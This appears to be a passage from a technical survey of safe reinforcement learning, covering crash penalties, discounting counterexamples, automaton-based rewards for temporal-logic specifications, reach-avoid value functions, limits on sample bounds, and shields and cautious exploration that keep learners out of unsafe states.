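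All three comparison algorithms learned to collect high rewards on short runs that often ended in a collision. With the learned penalty, the failure rate was much lower and the robot could still complete the task. Its returns were also lower, partly because the reward favoured driving straight towards the goal. For plain TRPO, the result shows only that a penalty of 1 was too small. The failure of the two constrained algorithms is more surprising, because a limit of 0 should have ruled out collisions. But the evidence comes from ten training runs per method on a task that the experimenters had modified. The method also applies only to unsafe states that end the run, and it gives them all the same penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase would therefore be penalised as much as hitting a baby.

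### Checking the theorem

The 2023 paper states a theorem in two parts, both meant to hold for any task rewards. First, if the reward for entering an unsafe sink is below the Minmax value, every optimal policy is safe. Second, if it is above that value, every optimal policy is unsafe. As printed, the first part needs correcting and the second is false.

The first part fails when two different policies are equally safe from every state, because their difference is zero, which makes C zero, and the formula divides by C. Such policies are common. For example, a robot that can pass an empty shelf on either side has two, and the chain-walk has them because both actions in its third state have the same effect. The paper's own calculation avoids the problem by counting only two "relevant" policies, but the definition of C doesn't include that exception. Defining C as the smallest nonzero difference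 repairs the first part, since the argument only compares unsafe policies with safe ones.

The three routes are a counterexample to the second part, that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the best policy unsafe. The formula gives 20, but with a reward of 1 per delivery, a penalty of 2 already makes the careful route the best. The claim also fails in an environment without randomness where the goal is one step away, the hazard is two steps away and each step has a penalty of 1. The formula gives 2, but the ordinary step penalty of 1 is already enough, because the agent loses 1 by reaching the goal and 2 by reaching the hazard. The formula's penalty may be necessary for the task rewards that most favour danger, but not for all task rewards.

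Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) correct this in a later version, a poster also titled *ROSARL*. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. They give lower and upper bounds rather than an exact formula, and these bounds depend on D and C. They also state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every environment.

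In the most recent version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) put the practical method first. They again use the difference between the lowest and highest estimated state values as the penalty, and stress that this works with any base algorithm and adds no settings for the designer to tune. This is convenient, but the difference doesn't directly measure how rare crashes are, and their rarity made the necessary penalty so large on the three routes.

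### Rewards that depend on the environment

Every sufficient penalty so far has depended on a property of the environment, either a ratio of probabilities, the delay H, or D and C. A designer who doesn't know these values can still specify "deliver without crashing", but can't choose the matching penalty. Littman, Topcu and colleagues made this dependence their main argument against reward functions in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017). They proposed geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), a variant of linear temporal logic whose operators expire with a fixed probability at each step, so that a learner can approximate them from finite runs. However, for "eventually goal", expiry works like a discount factor, so it also favours short routes.

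*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alur, Bansal and colleagues, proves that with discounting, changing the size of the penalty can't always solve the problem. For some sets of states and actions, every discounted reward fails under some transition probabilities, meaning that a policy that maximises the reward doesn't maximise the probability of reaching the goal. This holds for every discount factor below 1, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

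The proof uses four states much like those in the example by Jothimurugan and colleagues, where a1 leads to the goal or a dead end and a2 to a waiting state. Since the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, the reward has to be fixed first and must then work for all of them. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a1 always reaches the goal and that the agent can never leave the waiting state. The reward must then give a1 a higher return than a2, by some gap.
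2. Because of discounting, there is a time t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most half of this gap.
3. Now give the waiting state a chance of leading to the goal at each step, so small that the agent is almost certainly still waiting at time t. This hardly changes the return of a2, although a2 now reaches the goal with probability 1.
4. Finally, lower a1's probability of reaching the goal to slightly below 1. Its return remains the higher one, although a2 is now the only action that is certain to reach the goal.

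Discounting can make the learner much less likely to reach the goal. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step in the goal, the learner chooses a1 even if a1 succeeds with probability only 0.1 and the waiting state leads to the goal with probability 0.01 per step. It then fails in 90% of runs, although it could always succeed by waiting. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the learner wait, but it chooses a1 again if the probability of leaving the waiting state falls to 0.0001 per step.

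Alur and colleagues note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety specifications. Suppose a robot patrols a building forever and has two policies that earn the same reward apart from crashes. Under the first, it crashes on the first step with probability 0.02 and never afterwards. Under the second, it crashes with probability 0.0001 at every step, so it is certain to crash eventually. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is about 0.020c for the first policy and 0.0098c for the second, so the learner chooses the second. Increasing c doesn't change this, because it multiplies both figures.

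Discounting cannot express a limit on whether a crash ever happens, but it may correctly express a designer's concern about when one happens. In that case, one could defend the learner's choice, since a robot that crashes after 10,000 steps on average has done a lot of useful work by then.

For any particular environment, a discount factor close enough to 1 can solve the problem. Alur and colleagues describe an earlier method that turns any linear temporal logic formula into a discounted reward. The method preserves the best policies when the discount factor is above some threshold, but that threshold depends on the transition probabilities. A related method has the same drawback, and its users simply set the corresponding parameter to a large default value.

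### Long-run averages and the stolen packet

Alur and colleagues show that rewards can express both kinds of requirement without discounting, using the long-run average reward. If the agent earns 0 until it first reaches the goal and 1 for every step after that, a run that reaches the goal has an average of 1, however long it took, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average is therefore the probability of F goal. For safety, the agent earns 1 for each step until the first violation and 0 afterwards, so the expected average is the probability that no violation ever happens. Such objectives are harder to learn from samples, because a learner never observes a whole infinite run.

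This construction needs a memory of whether the goal or the violation has already occurred. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, by Voloshin, Le and colleagues, gives an example of what can go wrong without one. A computer has to send a packet to another computer without interference. Under the first policy, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. Under the second, a hacker steals it with probability p and otherwise it arrives unread, so only this policy can deliver the packet safely.

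Suppose the designer charges a recurring cost R once the packet has arrived and S once it has been stolen. The long-run average costs are

first policy: R,

second policy: pS + (1 − p)R.

The second policy has the lower expected penalty only if R is greater than S, which means penalising receipt of the packet more than its theft. Penalising theft more, which is the natural choice, favours the first policy. With p = 0.1, R = 1 and S = 10, the expected penalty is 1 for the first policy and 1.9 for the second, and raising S would widen the difference.

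The paradox arises because the harm in the first policy happens before the final state, and a long-run average disregards any single past event. The final state "received" is also the same whether or not the hacker has read the packet, so the designer can't give the two outcomes different costs. Splitting it into "received unread" and "received after reading" removes the paradox. If "received unread" has a cost of 0 and both "received after reading" and "stolen" have a cost of 1, the first policy has a cost of 1 and the second has a cost of p. An automaton that records violations splits the state in this way automatically, as in planning with a known model.

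Voloshin and colleagues take the requirement out of the cost altogether. They consider only the policies most likely to satisfy the formula, here "always be safe", and use the cost to choose among them. No cost can then make the first policy optimal, because its probability of satisfying the formula is zero. But this is a strict priority order, so Freire and Delgado's objection to such orders applies too.

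### Fewer numbers to choose

Other methods keep the penalty but apply it more selectively. Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalise only runs that exceed the cost limit. If a robot may spend up to three steps in the loading bay, for example, it would receive no penalty for the first three, whereas an ordinary penalty per step also discourages visits that the limit allows.

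Some methods dispense with the penalty. The 2025 paper *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* treats reaching the goal and avoiding hazards as hard constraints, so the designer does not have to weight one against the other. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes a requirement of zero crash probability as the limiting case in which the permitted cost is zero or the cost of a failure is infinite. No finite penalty meets that requirement in every environment. The paper instead enforces it with a filter that replaces unsafe actions before the system takes them, so the reward only has to describe the task.

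## Learning a policy from a goal and a safety requirement

When a requirement is written as a temporal-logic formula, a learner can run the formula's automaton alongside the environment and take its rewards from the automaton's state, so the designer doesn't have to write the rewards by hand. Other methods keep numerical scores but judge a run by its worst moment instead of by a sum. Neither approach needs to know the transition probabilities. But without some further knowledge of the environment or a limit on time, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem.

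### Rewards from the automaton

A learner can't compute the product of the MDP and the automaton, because it doesn't have the transition probabilities. It can move through the product without computing it, by storing the automaton's current state and updating that state from the label of each MDP state it reaches.

For the reach-avoid formula ¬unsafe U goal, the automaton has three states: "under way", "delivered" and "violated". Only "delivered" is accepting, and only accepting states earn a reward. "Violated" is a trap state, so a run that enters it earns nothing from then on, even if the robot later reaches the customer's door.

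Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to every formula of linear temporal logic. Some formulas describe tasks that never end, such as "visit the charger again and again". Their automata accept a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. The reward R and the discount factor Γ both depend on whether the current state s of the product is accepting:

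R(s) = 1 − γ_B and Γ(s) = γ_B if s is accepting,

R(s) = 0 and Γ(s) = γ otherwise.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of all the states before it. A run that stays in accepting states forever therefore has a return of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1.

The two rates matter for runs that visit accepting states only occasionally. Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999 in their experiments. With these rates, a run that is in an accepting state at every hundredth step, starting with the first, has a return of about 0.91. With a single rate of 0.99999, its return would be about 0.01, although it satisfies the formula just as well as a run that never leaves the accepting states. A run that visits accepting states only ten times violates the formula, and its return with the two rates is at most 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.10.

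Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every policy's expected return approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as γ and γ_B approach 1, provided that γ_B does so more slowly, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0. Above some threshold for γ, the policy with the highest return therefore also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Finding that threshold would require knowing the smallest nonzero difference in satisfaction probability between any two policies, because each policy's expected return must be within half of that difference of its satisfaction probability.

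This threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as Alur and colleagues pointed out. In the four-state example, the scheme ranks waiting for the goal above the 50% gamble only if the chance of leaving the waiting state is above (1 − γ)/γ per step, the same break-even point as under ordinary discounting. With γ = 0.99999, this break-even chance is about one in 100,000. So the two rates solve the problem of infrequent visits, but the scheme can still rank a risky route above a sufficiently slow one.

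Setting γ to exactly 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the learning rule then has several solutions, as the planner's equations for V did. A learner whose estimates all start at 1 may never lower them.

Like the joined formula, the scheme also treats a crash as no worse than a return to base. On the three delivery routes, a crash moves the automaton to "violated" and a return to base leaves it in "under way" forever, but both receive a reward of 0.

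### A robot among unsafe cells

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a small grid in which some cells have the label a, b or c. A robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. If it hits a wall or an obstacle, it stays where it is. The cells labelled a or b are safe and absorbing, those labelled c are unsafe, and the formula is

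(F G a ∨ F G b) ∧ G ¬c,

where ∨ means "or". The robot must end up in a for good or in b for good, and must never enter c. The automaton has 4 states and the product 80, which makes 20 cells. The learner used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state and corrects it after every move. It trained on 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, each from a random starting state.

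The shortest way from the corner cell (0, 0) to a safe absorbing cell leads through (1, 2) to (1, 3), but on this route the robot slips into an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. Under the learned policy, the robot instead goes to (3, 1) and chooses "up" there. The absorbing cells (3, 0) and (3, 2) are to the left and right, so the robot enters one only by slipping, which happens with probability 0.2 per attempt. This may take a while, but the robot reaches a safe absorbing cell with probability 1 and never enters an unsafe cell.

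The unsafe cells appear to be sinks only in the product. Bozkurt and colleagues describe only the cells labelled a or b as absorbing, and they attribute the lost reward to the automaton's trap state, not to anything that holds the robot in place. So the robot could drive through an unsafe cell in the grid and carry on. This makes the experiment a case of passing hazards, in which a safety requirement does change the ranking of policies.

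The learner's estimates were least accurate at (1, 2) and (4, 2). A run from either cell has a return of about 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it takes many runs to average out the noise.

A longer formula makes the product grow quickly. In another test, on a 20-cell grid, the robot has to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. With probability 0.1 it bumps into the wall and wakes the baby, and then it has to notify an adult. This formula has six parts and its automaton has 47 states, so the product has 940 states. The learned policy returns to the charger when the baby is asleep and takes the shortest path to the adult when the baby is awake.

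### "Avoid bombs" and "avoid bombs and reach the goal"

Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used automata to train a different kind of policy, and compared a safety requirement alone with one joined to a goal. Their policies are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and learn only from recorded runs. Given the start of a run, the network predicts the next state, action or reward.

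A network trained this way imitates its data, including the unsafe parts. Ansarifard and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss. They sample runs from the network and pass them through a probabilistic version of the automaton to estimate the probability P that a run satisfies the formula. The added term is −log P. A weight α balances the two terms, from plain imitation at α = 0 to using only the formula term at α = 1.

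The test environment is a grid with walls, bombs and several goal cells. Entering a bomb cell ends the episode, and so does reaching a goal. The two formulas are G ¬bomb and G ¬bomb ∧ F goal. For one of the two network types, the Trajectory Transformer, the paper reports these results at the best weight for each formula:

| Training | Reached a goal | Hit a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| No formula | 1.8% | 64.7% |
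| Avoid bombs (α = 0.8) | 2.7% | 47.0% |
| Avoid bombs and reach the goal (α = 0.1) | 4.7% | 65.0% |

The network hit fewer bombs with the pure safety formula. With the joined formula, it reached the goal more often but hit as many bombs as before. This fits the earlier argument about unsafe sinks, since bombs and goals both end the episode here. The measured satisfaction rates for the joined formula equal the goal rates (1.8% and 4.7%).

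The comparison is weak evidence, though. It rests on three training runs on one map, and the two formulas have different weights, so part of the difference may come from α.

The other network type, the Decision Transformer, gave all-or-nothing results. Without a formula, it always hit a bomb. Trained on either formula, it always reached a goal at α = 0.8, but at α = 0.6 it neither reached a goal nor hit a bomb. That outcome fully satisfies "avoid bombs" but fails the joined formula as completely as hitting a bomb does, so the joined formula can't explain why the network stopped hitting bombs.

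### Scoring a run by its worst moment

Summing rewards lets good steps make up for bad ones, which is why the size of a penalty matters so much. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with minima and maxima. The designer supplies two functions of the state, l(s) and g(s). The function l(s) is negative inside the target and positive outside it, while g(s) is positive in unsafe states and negative elsewhere. For the delivery robot, l could be the distance to the customer's door minus one metre, and g could be one metre minus the distance to the staircase.

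The value of a step t is the larger of l at step t and the highest g up to and including step t. A run's score is the smallest value over all its steps, and lower scores are better. The score is negative only if the robot reaches the target at some step and has not been in an unsafe state by then.

Let V(s) be the best score that any policy can achieve from s, in a world where actions have no random outcomes. It satisfies the reach-avoid Bellman equation:

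V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over a of V(s′) } }.

From the inside out, the terms work as follows.

- "min over a of V(s′)" is the best score available from the next state.
- "min{ l(s), … }" lets the robot count its present position as the arrival if that gives a better score than going on.
- "max{ g(s), … }" means that the score can never be better than the present danger allows, whatever happens later.

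Suppose the robot's run has four steps, with l and g in metres. A given run involves no choice of action, so one can compute V backwards from the last step.

| Step | l | g | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −3 | max{−3, min{5, −0.5}} = −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | max{−0.5, min{3, −1}} = −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | max{−2, min{1, −1}} = −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | max{−3, −1} = −1 |

The run succeeds with a score of −0.5, which comes from step 2, when the robot passed the staircase with half a metre to spare. If g had been +0.5 at that step, the score at step 1 would have been +0.5, a failure even though the robot would still have delivered. If the robot had stopped at step 3, with l = 1, the score would have been +1, also a failure.

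The designer has no penalty to tune here, because success or failure depends only on the sign of the score. Multiplying g by 100 changes the size of some scores but never their sign.

As it stands, however, the equation is unsuitable for Q-learning. If the robot never leaves its base, any number between g(base) and l(base) solves the equation for the base. Hsu and colleagues therefore introduce a discount factor, which they interpret as the probability that the run continues for another step:

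V(s) = γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over a of V(s′) } } + (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) }.

The last term is the score of a run that stops immediately. For γ = 0.9, the four scores in the example become 0.365, −0.15, −0.8 and −1, so the first step now counts as a failure. For γ = 0.99, the score at step 1 is about −0.41, and the run counts as a success again.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted equation may reject a state from which the robot could succeed, but never accepts one from which it couldn't, and that the set of wrongly rejected states shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1. Ordinary discounting has no such guarantee, and it made a learner prefer a short, risky route. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation for related problems, intended to leave the boundary between success and failure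 unchanged.

The proof covers exact solutions. Solving the equation on a grid of points becomes impractical beyond about five continuous variables, so for larger systems Hsu and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the solution. The network can overestimate or underestimate it, so they treat its output as untrusted and have a supervisor check it before the system acts.

### Staying safe after the goal

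The reach-avoid score does not depend on what happens after the robot arrives. If the customer's door opens onto a slope from which the robot is bound to slide down the stairs, the four-step run still scores −0.5.

Hsu and colleagues explain that from some states the robot can either reach the goal or stay safe forever, but not both, because the two need different actions. Solving the two problems separately and keeping the states that appear in both solutions would wrongly include these states.

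*Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* uses two stages to solve the stricter problem of reaching the goal and always avoiding the hazards. It first computes how safe the robot can remain for ever from each state, ignoring the goal. It then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which a goal state counts as reached only if the robot can stay safe from there on, which excludes the door above the slope.

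The best action can now depend on the past. In the paper's example, a robot must always avoid a fire, and should avoid a banana peel unless it lies on the only path to the robot's target. Whether the robot should step on the peel therefore depends on whether it has already reached the target. To account for this, the method adds two numbers to the state, the best goal score and the worst hazard score so far. The paper proves that, when outcomes are not random, no other information about the past would help.

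A small grid test shows the difference between the two formulations. The agent drifts upwards and can only steer left, right or straight on. A policy trained on the reach-avoid equation got past the obstacle but sometimes ended in a position where a later collision was inevitable.

The paper also tests the method on *Hopper*, where the robot's head must reach a high target without touching the floor or a wall, and on a simulated F16 aircraft that must fly through a target region inside a fenced corridor. Over 1,000 runs per task, the method succeeded more often than a constrained learner and the standard reach-avoid methods, and took fewer steps on average. In these tests the algorithm learns both stages at the same time with randomised policies, which the theorems do not cover.

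### Random outcomes and running costs

When outcomes are random, a learner has to average scores over runs, so the size of the scores matters again. Suppose a delivery scores −1, a return to base +1 and a crash +c, with lower scores being better. The expected score is −0.95 + 0.05c for the fast route and −0.80 for the careful one. The careful route is therefore better only if c is greater than 3, so c again acts as a crash penalty.

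A learner can avoid this by estimating the probability of success directly. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that, for a fixed time limit, the probability of reaching the target before any unsafe state equals the value of an ordinary sum of rewards, so standard algorithms can learn it. But this probability still does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

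Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, combine a threshold on this probability with running costs. Their example is a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker, with probability at least p, and use as little battery charge as possible. Where no policy can achieve p, the vehicle should maximise its probability of success instead. In the notation used above, their equation for a given policy is

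V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ E[V(s′)] } },

where E is the average over the policy's actions and their outcomes. The function g is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, and l is −M in the target and positive elsewhere, for some constant M. They prove that if V(s) is negative, the policy succeeds from s with probability at least −V(s)/M.

On the three delivery routes, a delivery has the value −M, a crash M and a return to base 0. With γ close to 1, the guaranteed probabilities are

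fast: 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90,

careful: 0.90 − 0 = 0.90,

careless: 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

These are all valid lower bounds, but for the fast and careless routes they lie below the true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, because each crash cancels out one delivery. The bound therefore separates the careful route from the careless one, which the exact probability couldn't do. With p = 0.85, the careless route would fail and the other two would pass. The one with the lower cost would then be chosen, even if it was the fast route, which crashes in 5% of runs.

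Discounting makes the bound much too low on long tasks. If a policy succeeds in 90% of runs, never crashes and takes 100 steps, then with γ = 0.99 the bound is about 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.33. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average discount over successful runs, here 0.37. They note that the corrected figure is an estimate and no longer a guaranteed bound. On the fast route, the corrected figure would still be 0.90 instead of 0.95.

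They tested the method on five simulated control tasks with p = 0.5, adding 10% noise to the actions in two of them. The closest competitor was RC-PPO, an earlier method for environments without randomness. After the same amount of training, the new method reached the goal in 78.5% of runs on the PointGoal task, against 62.3% for RC-PPO, and in 88.7% of runs on FixedWing, against 74.0%. It also had the lowest costs on both of these tasks and on the two noisy ones.

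Much of the gain came from feedback given before the robot reaches the goal. On the noisy *Hopper* task, policies learned with a simpler equation, which gives a signal only on arrival, reached the goal in 32% of runs, compared with 94% for the full equation.

The threshold had a large effect at the extremes. With p = 0 on noisy *Hopper*, the robot hardly moved, because standing still has the lowest cost. Values between 0.1 and 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply and the success rate barely improved.

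A threshold of 0.5 on reaching the goal safely is a weak safety requirement, because a policy that crashes in half its runs can meet it. The learned policies exceeded the threshold, with high success rates, but an operator who needs a limit on crashes would still have to add one.

### Why no algorithm has a general sample bound

For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that, with probability at least 1 − p, at most N of the policies the algorithm outputs are more than ε worse than the best one. N depends only on p, ε, the size of the specification and the numbers of states and actions.

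Alur and colleagues prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements. Their proof needs only three states. Suppose a robot has to patrol a building for ever without crashing. It can stay in the hall, or move to the warehouse, from which it can't return. There are two possible buildings:

- In building A the hall is perfectly safe, and the warehouse floor gives way with probability δ at each step.
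- In building B the warehouse is perfectly safe, and the hall floor gives way with probability δ at each step.

In building A, the best policy is to stay in the hall forever, which is safe with probability 1. A robot in the warehouse is certain to crash eventually. In building B, the robot should move at once. For ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both buildings.

Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to output at most N = 1,000,000 bad policies, and let δ be one in 20 million. In either building, there is about a 90% chance that it never sees a floor give way in its first 2,000,001 steps. Its observations are then the same in both buildings. Each policy it outputs is bad in at least one building, so more than a million of the 2,000,001 policies must be bad in one of them, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument works for any N if δ is small enough.

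The argument works because a safety requirement has no time limit. A risk too small to notice in millions of steps still makes a crash certain eventually, so a tiny error in an estimated probability can turn the best policy into the worst. If the requirement covered only 1,000 steps, the chance of a crash would be at most 0.00005, and either choice would be close to the best. In concurrent work that Alur and colleagues summarise, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that a PAC algorithm exists for a formula if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it.

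Reachability requirements also fail the test, and Alur and colleagues say their proof can be adapted to cover reachability. A learner that has waited a million steps for a door to open can't tell whether the door opens once in 20 million steps or never.

All of this is consistent with the result of Bozkurt and colleagues. Their learner converges to the right policy if γ is high enough and training never stops, but there is no bound on how long that takes. Alur and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm converges for all temporal-logic formulas without knowing something about the environment. They observe that existing algorithms often work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments have structure that the worst cases lack.

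### Knowledge that restores a bound

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, review the kinds of extra information that have made a bound possible.

- Knowing which transitions are possible is enough. In the building example, the learner would know from the start which floor can give way.
- A lower bound on the probability of every possible transition also works. If nothing that can happen has a probability below 0.01, then after 1,000 tries of an action without a crash, the chance of having missed a possible crash is about 0.00004.
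- Another approach uses the mixing time, which is roughly how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

All three describe the environment, and the guarantee fails if the description is wrong. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee instead propose a quantity that the user can choose, the expected conditional distance of a policy. This is the average number of steps the policy takes to reach the target, counting a run that never gets there as 0. Given a limit ℓ on this distance, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy among those that meet the limit. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with ℓ and the size of the problem. A run that has gone on much longer than ℓ without reaching the target will probably never reach it, so the learner can stop it.

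Some dependence on the distance is unavoidable. Svoboda and colleagues construct an environment in which the learner needs ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach a state with two actions, one leading to the target and the other to a sink. Until it reaches that state, it can only guess which action leads to the target. With ℓ = 1,002, every algorithm has at least a 10% chance of outputting 400 or more bad policies. Even in a small environment, the distance can be more than a million, as in a chain of 21 states where each step forward succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends the system back to the start.

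If training runs end at the first unsafe state, reaching the goal safely becomes a plain reachability problem, so the method covers ¬unsafe U goal. It doesn't cover G ¬unsafe, because the method measures distance to a point of arrival, and a run that only has to stay safe forever has no such point.

The choice of ℓ also changes which policy is best. In the four-state example with a 1% chance per step of leaving the waiting state, waiting reaches the goal with probability 1 but has an expected distance of 101 steps. With ℓ = 10, the best permitted policy waits in only about 9% of runs and gambles in the rest, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.55.

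## Keeping a learner out of unsafe states during training

A penalty for crashing, or a trap state that ends all reward, changes a learner's estimates only after a crash. A crash in a simulator does little harm, because the program resets the run. But a real delivery robot that falls down the stairs may be beyond repair, and may injure someone. To avoid even the first crash, the learner needs information from a source other than crashing.

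### Why ordinary exploration needs failures

A learner needs about 1,800 attempts to estimate the fast route's 5% crash probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 90 of those attempts will end in a crash.

*Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2019) describes two assumptions behind most exploration methods. The first, "soft safety", is that the learner may visit unsafe states, including sinks, whatever the consequences. Most physical systems can't be trained this way, because they may break before they have explored anything useful.

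The second assumption is ergodicity, which means that from every state some policy eventually leads to every other state. A learner can then explore by favouring the states it has visited least, since it can always come back. Sinks violate this assumption by definition, so a guarantee that relies on it doesn't apply to a building with a staircase that the robot can fall down but not climb. Hazards that the learner can leave are compatible with ergodicity, but a learner that explores this way will visit them if it has rarely been there.

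### Computing a shield

A shield is a component that removes or replaces unsafe actions before the system carries them out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one in advance from the safety requirement and a rough model of the environment. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While its inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second always flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the learner's task is to keep energy use low.

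The computation has five steps:

1. Write the requirement as a safety automaton. For the tank, it keeps track of the valve's setting and of how recently it changed, and moves to an error state after a violation.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that describes what can happen after each action. With the valve open, for instance, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second. The abstraction contains no probabilities and no energy costs, but it has to include everything that the real tank can do.
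3. Combine the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the controller then picks an action. The controller loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. Find all the states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. This set, the winning region, is the safe region familiar from planning with a known model.
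5. In each of these states, allow exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another state in the set.

The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can flow in, so opening it at 94 litres could raise the level to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could use up 3 litres.

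Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. But a cautious abstraction still produces a restrictive shield. If the designer allowed for an inflow of up to 10 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 69 litres instead of 93.

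For the delivery robot, an exact shield leaves only the careful route, as pruning did in planning. The safety requirement itself lowers the delivery rate, and any further loss comes from the abstraction or from how the learner uses the shield.

### Before or after the learner

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions at each step. A post-posed shield replaces the learner's chosen action with a safe one if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy that has finished training. If the learner submits a ranking of several actions, the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

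When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the learner has to record a reward for the action it originally chose. It can record either a punishment or the reward that the replacement earned.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings, and computing each shield took at most about two seconds.

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls, and in one of them without hitting a moving opponent. Only learners without a shield received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, the only learner that found the best path had a shield, ranked three actions and received no punishment for corrections. Shielded learners that proposed a single action or received punishments settled on worse paths.
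- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it still crashed at the end of training, while with one it never crashed and learned faster.
- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. It prevented all violations and left the learner's performance unchanged.
- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but those with a shield needed much less time.

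These shields reduced performance little or not at all, and often improved it, but the conditions were favourable. In the grid worlds the abstraction was exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. A physical robot's shield would have to rely on sensors and a more conservative model. The grid results also show that performance depends on what the learner records after a correction, even with the same shield.

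### Estimating the risk while learning

When no abstraction of the whole environment is available, the learner can estimate the danger near its current position. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) compare this to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off a little, lands again and gradually hovers for longer.

The agent starts with a possibly wrong belief about how its own moves work, and it can see which nearby states are unsafe. Before each move, it estimates the probability that each action will lead to an unsafe state within the next few steps. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that all later actions are the worst possible ones. The agent then rules out every action whose estimated risk reaches a "critical probability" set by the designer. In an unfamiliar state, it may take only the safest remaining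 action. As it visits the state more often, it may choose among more actions and looks fewer steps ahead. A second, optimistic learner uses Q-learning to estimate which actions best satisfy the task formula.

In the first experiment, a robot crossed a bridge between unsafe cells on a slippery 20-by-20 grid. Its moves succeeded 85% of the time, although its initial estimate was 100%, and failed moves took it to a random nearby cell. The second experiment was a game of *Pacman* with more than 80,000 states.

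| Experiment | Failures without caution | Failures with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 500 episodes | 36.48% | 0% |
| *Pacman*, 20,000 episodes | 52.69% | 10.77% |

On the grid, the cautious learner also converged after 170 episodes instead of 500. But Hasanbeig and colleagues set the critical probability to 0.82, close to the moves' 85% success rate, and the range of sight to two cells, close to the gap at the bridge. They note that a designer who doesn't know the environment should choose more conservative values. Even without this tuning, 500 episodes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

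In *Pacman*, a failure rate of 10.77% still means about 2,150 failures during training. That is tolerable in a game, but not for a robot. The cautious player also took longer paths to win. (One figure in the paper doesn't fit the others. It puts the first win without caution at 80,000 episodes, although the results table has that learner winning 47% of its first 20,000.)

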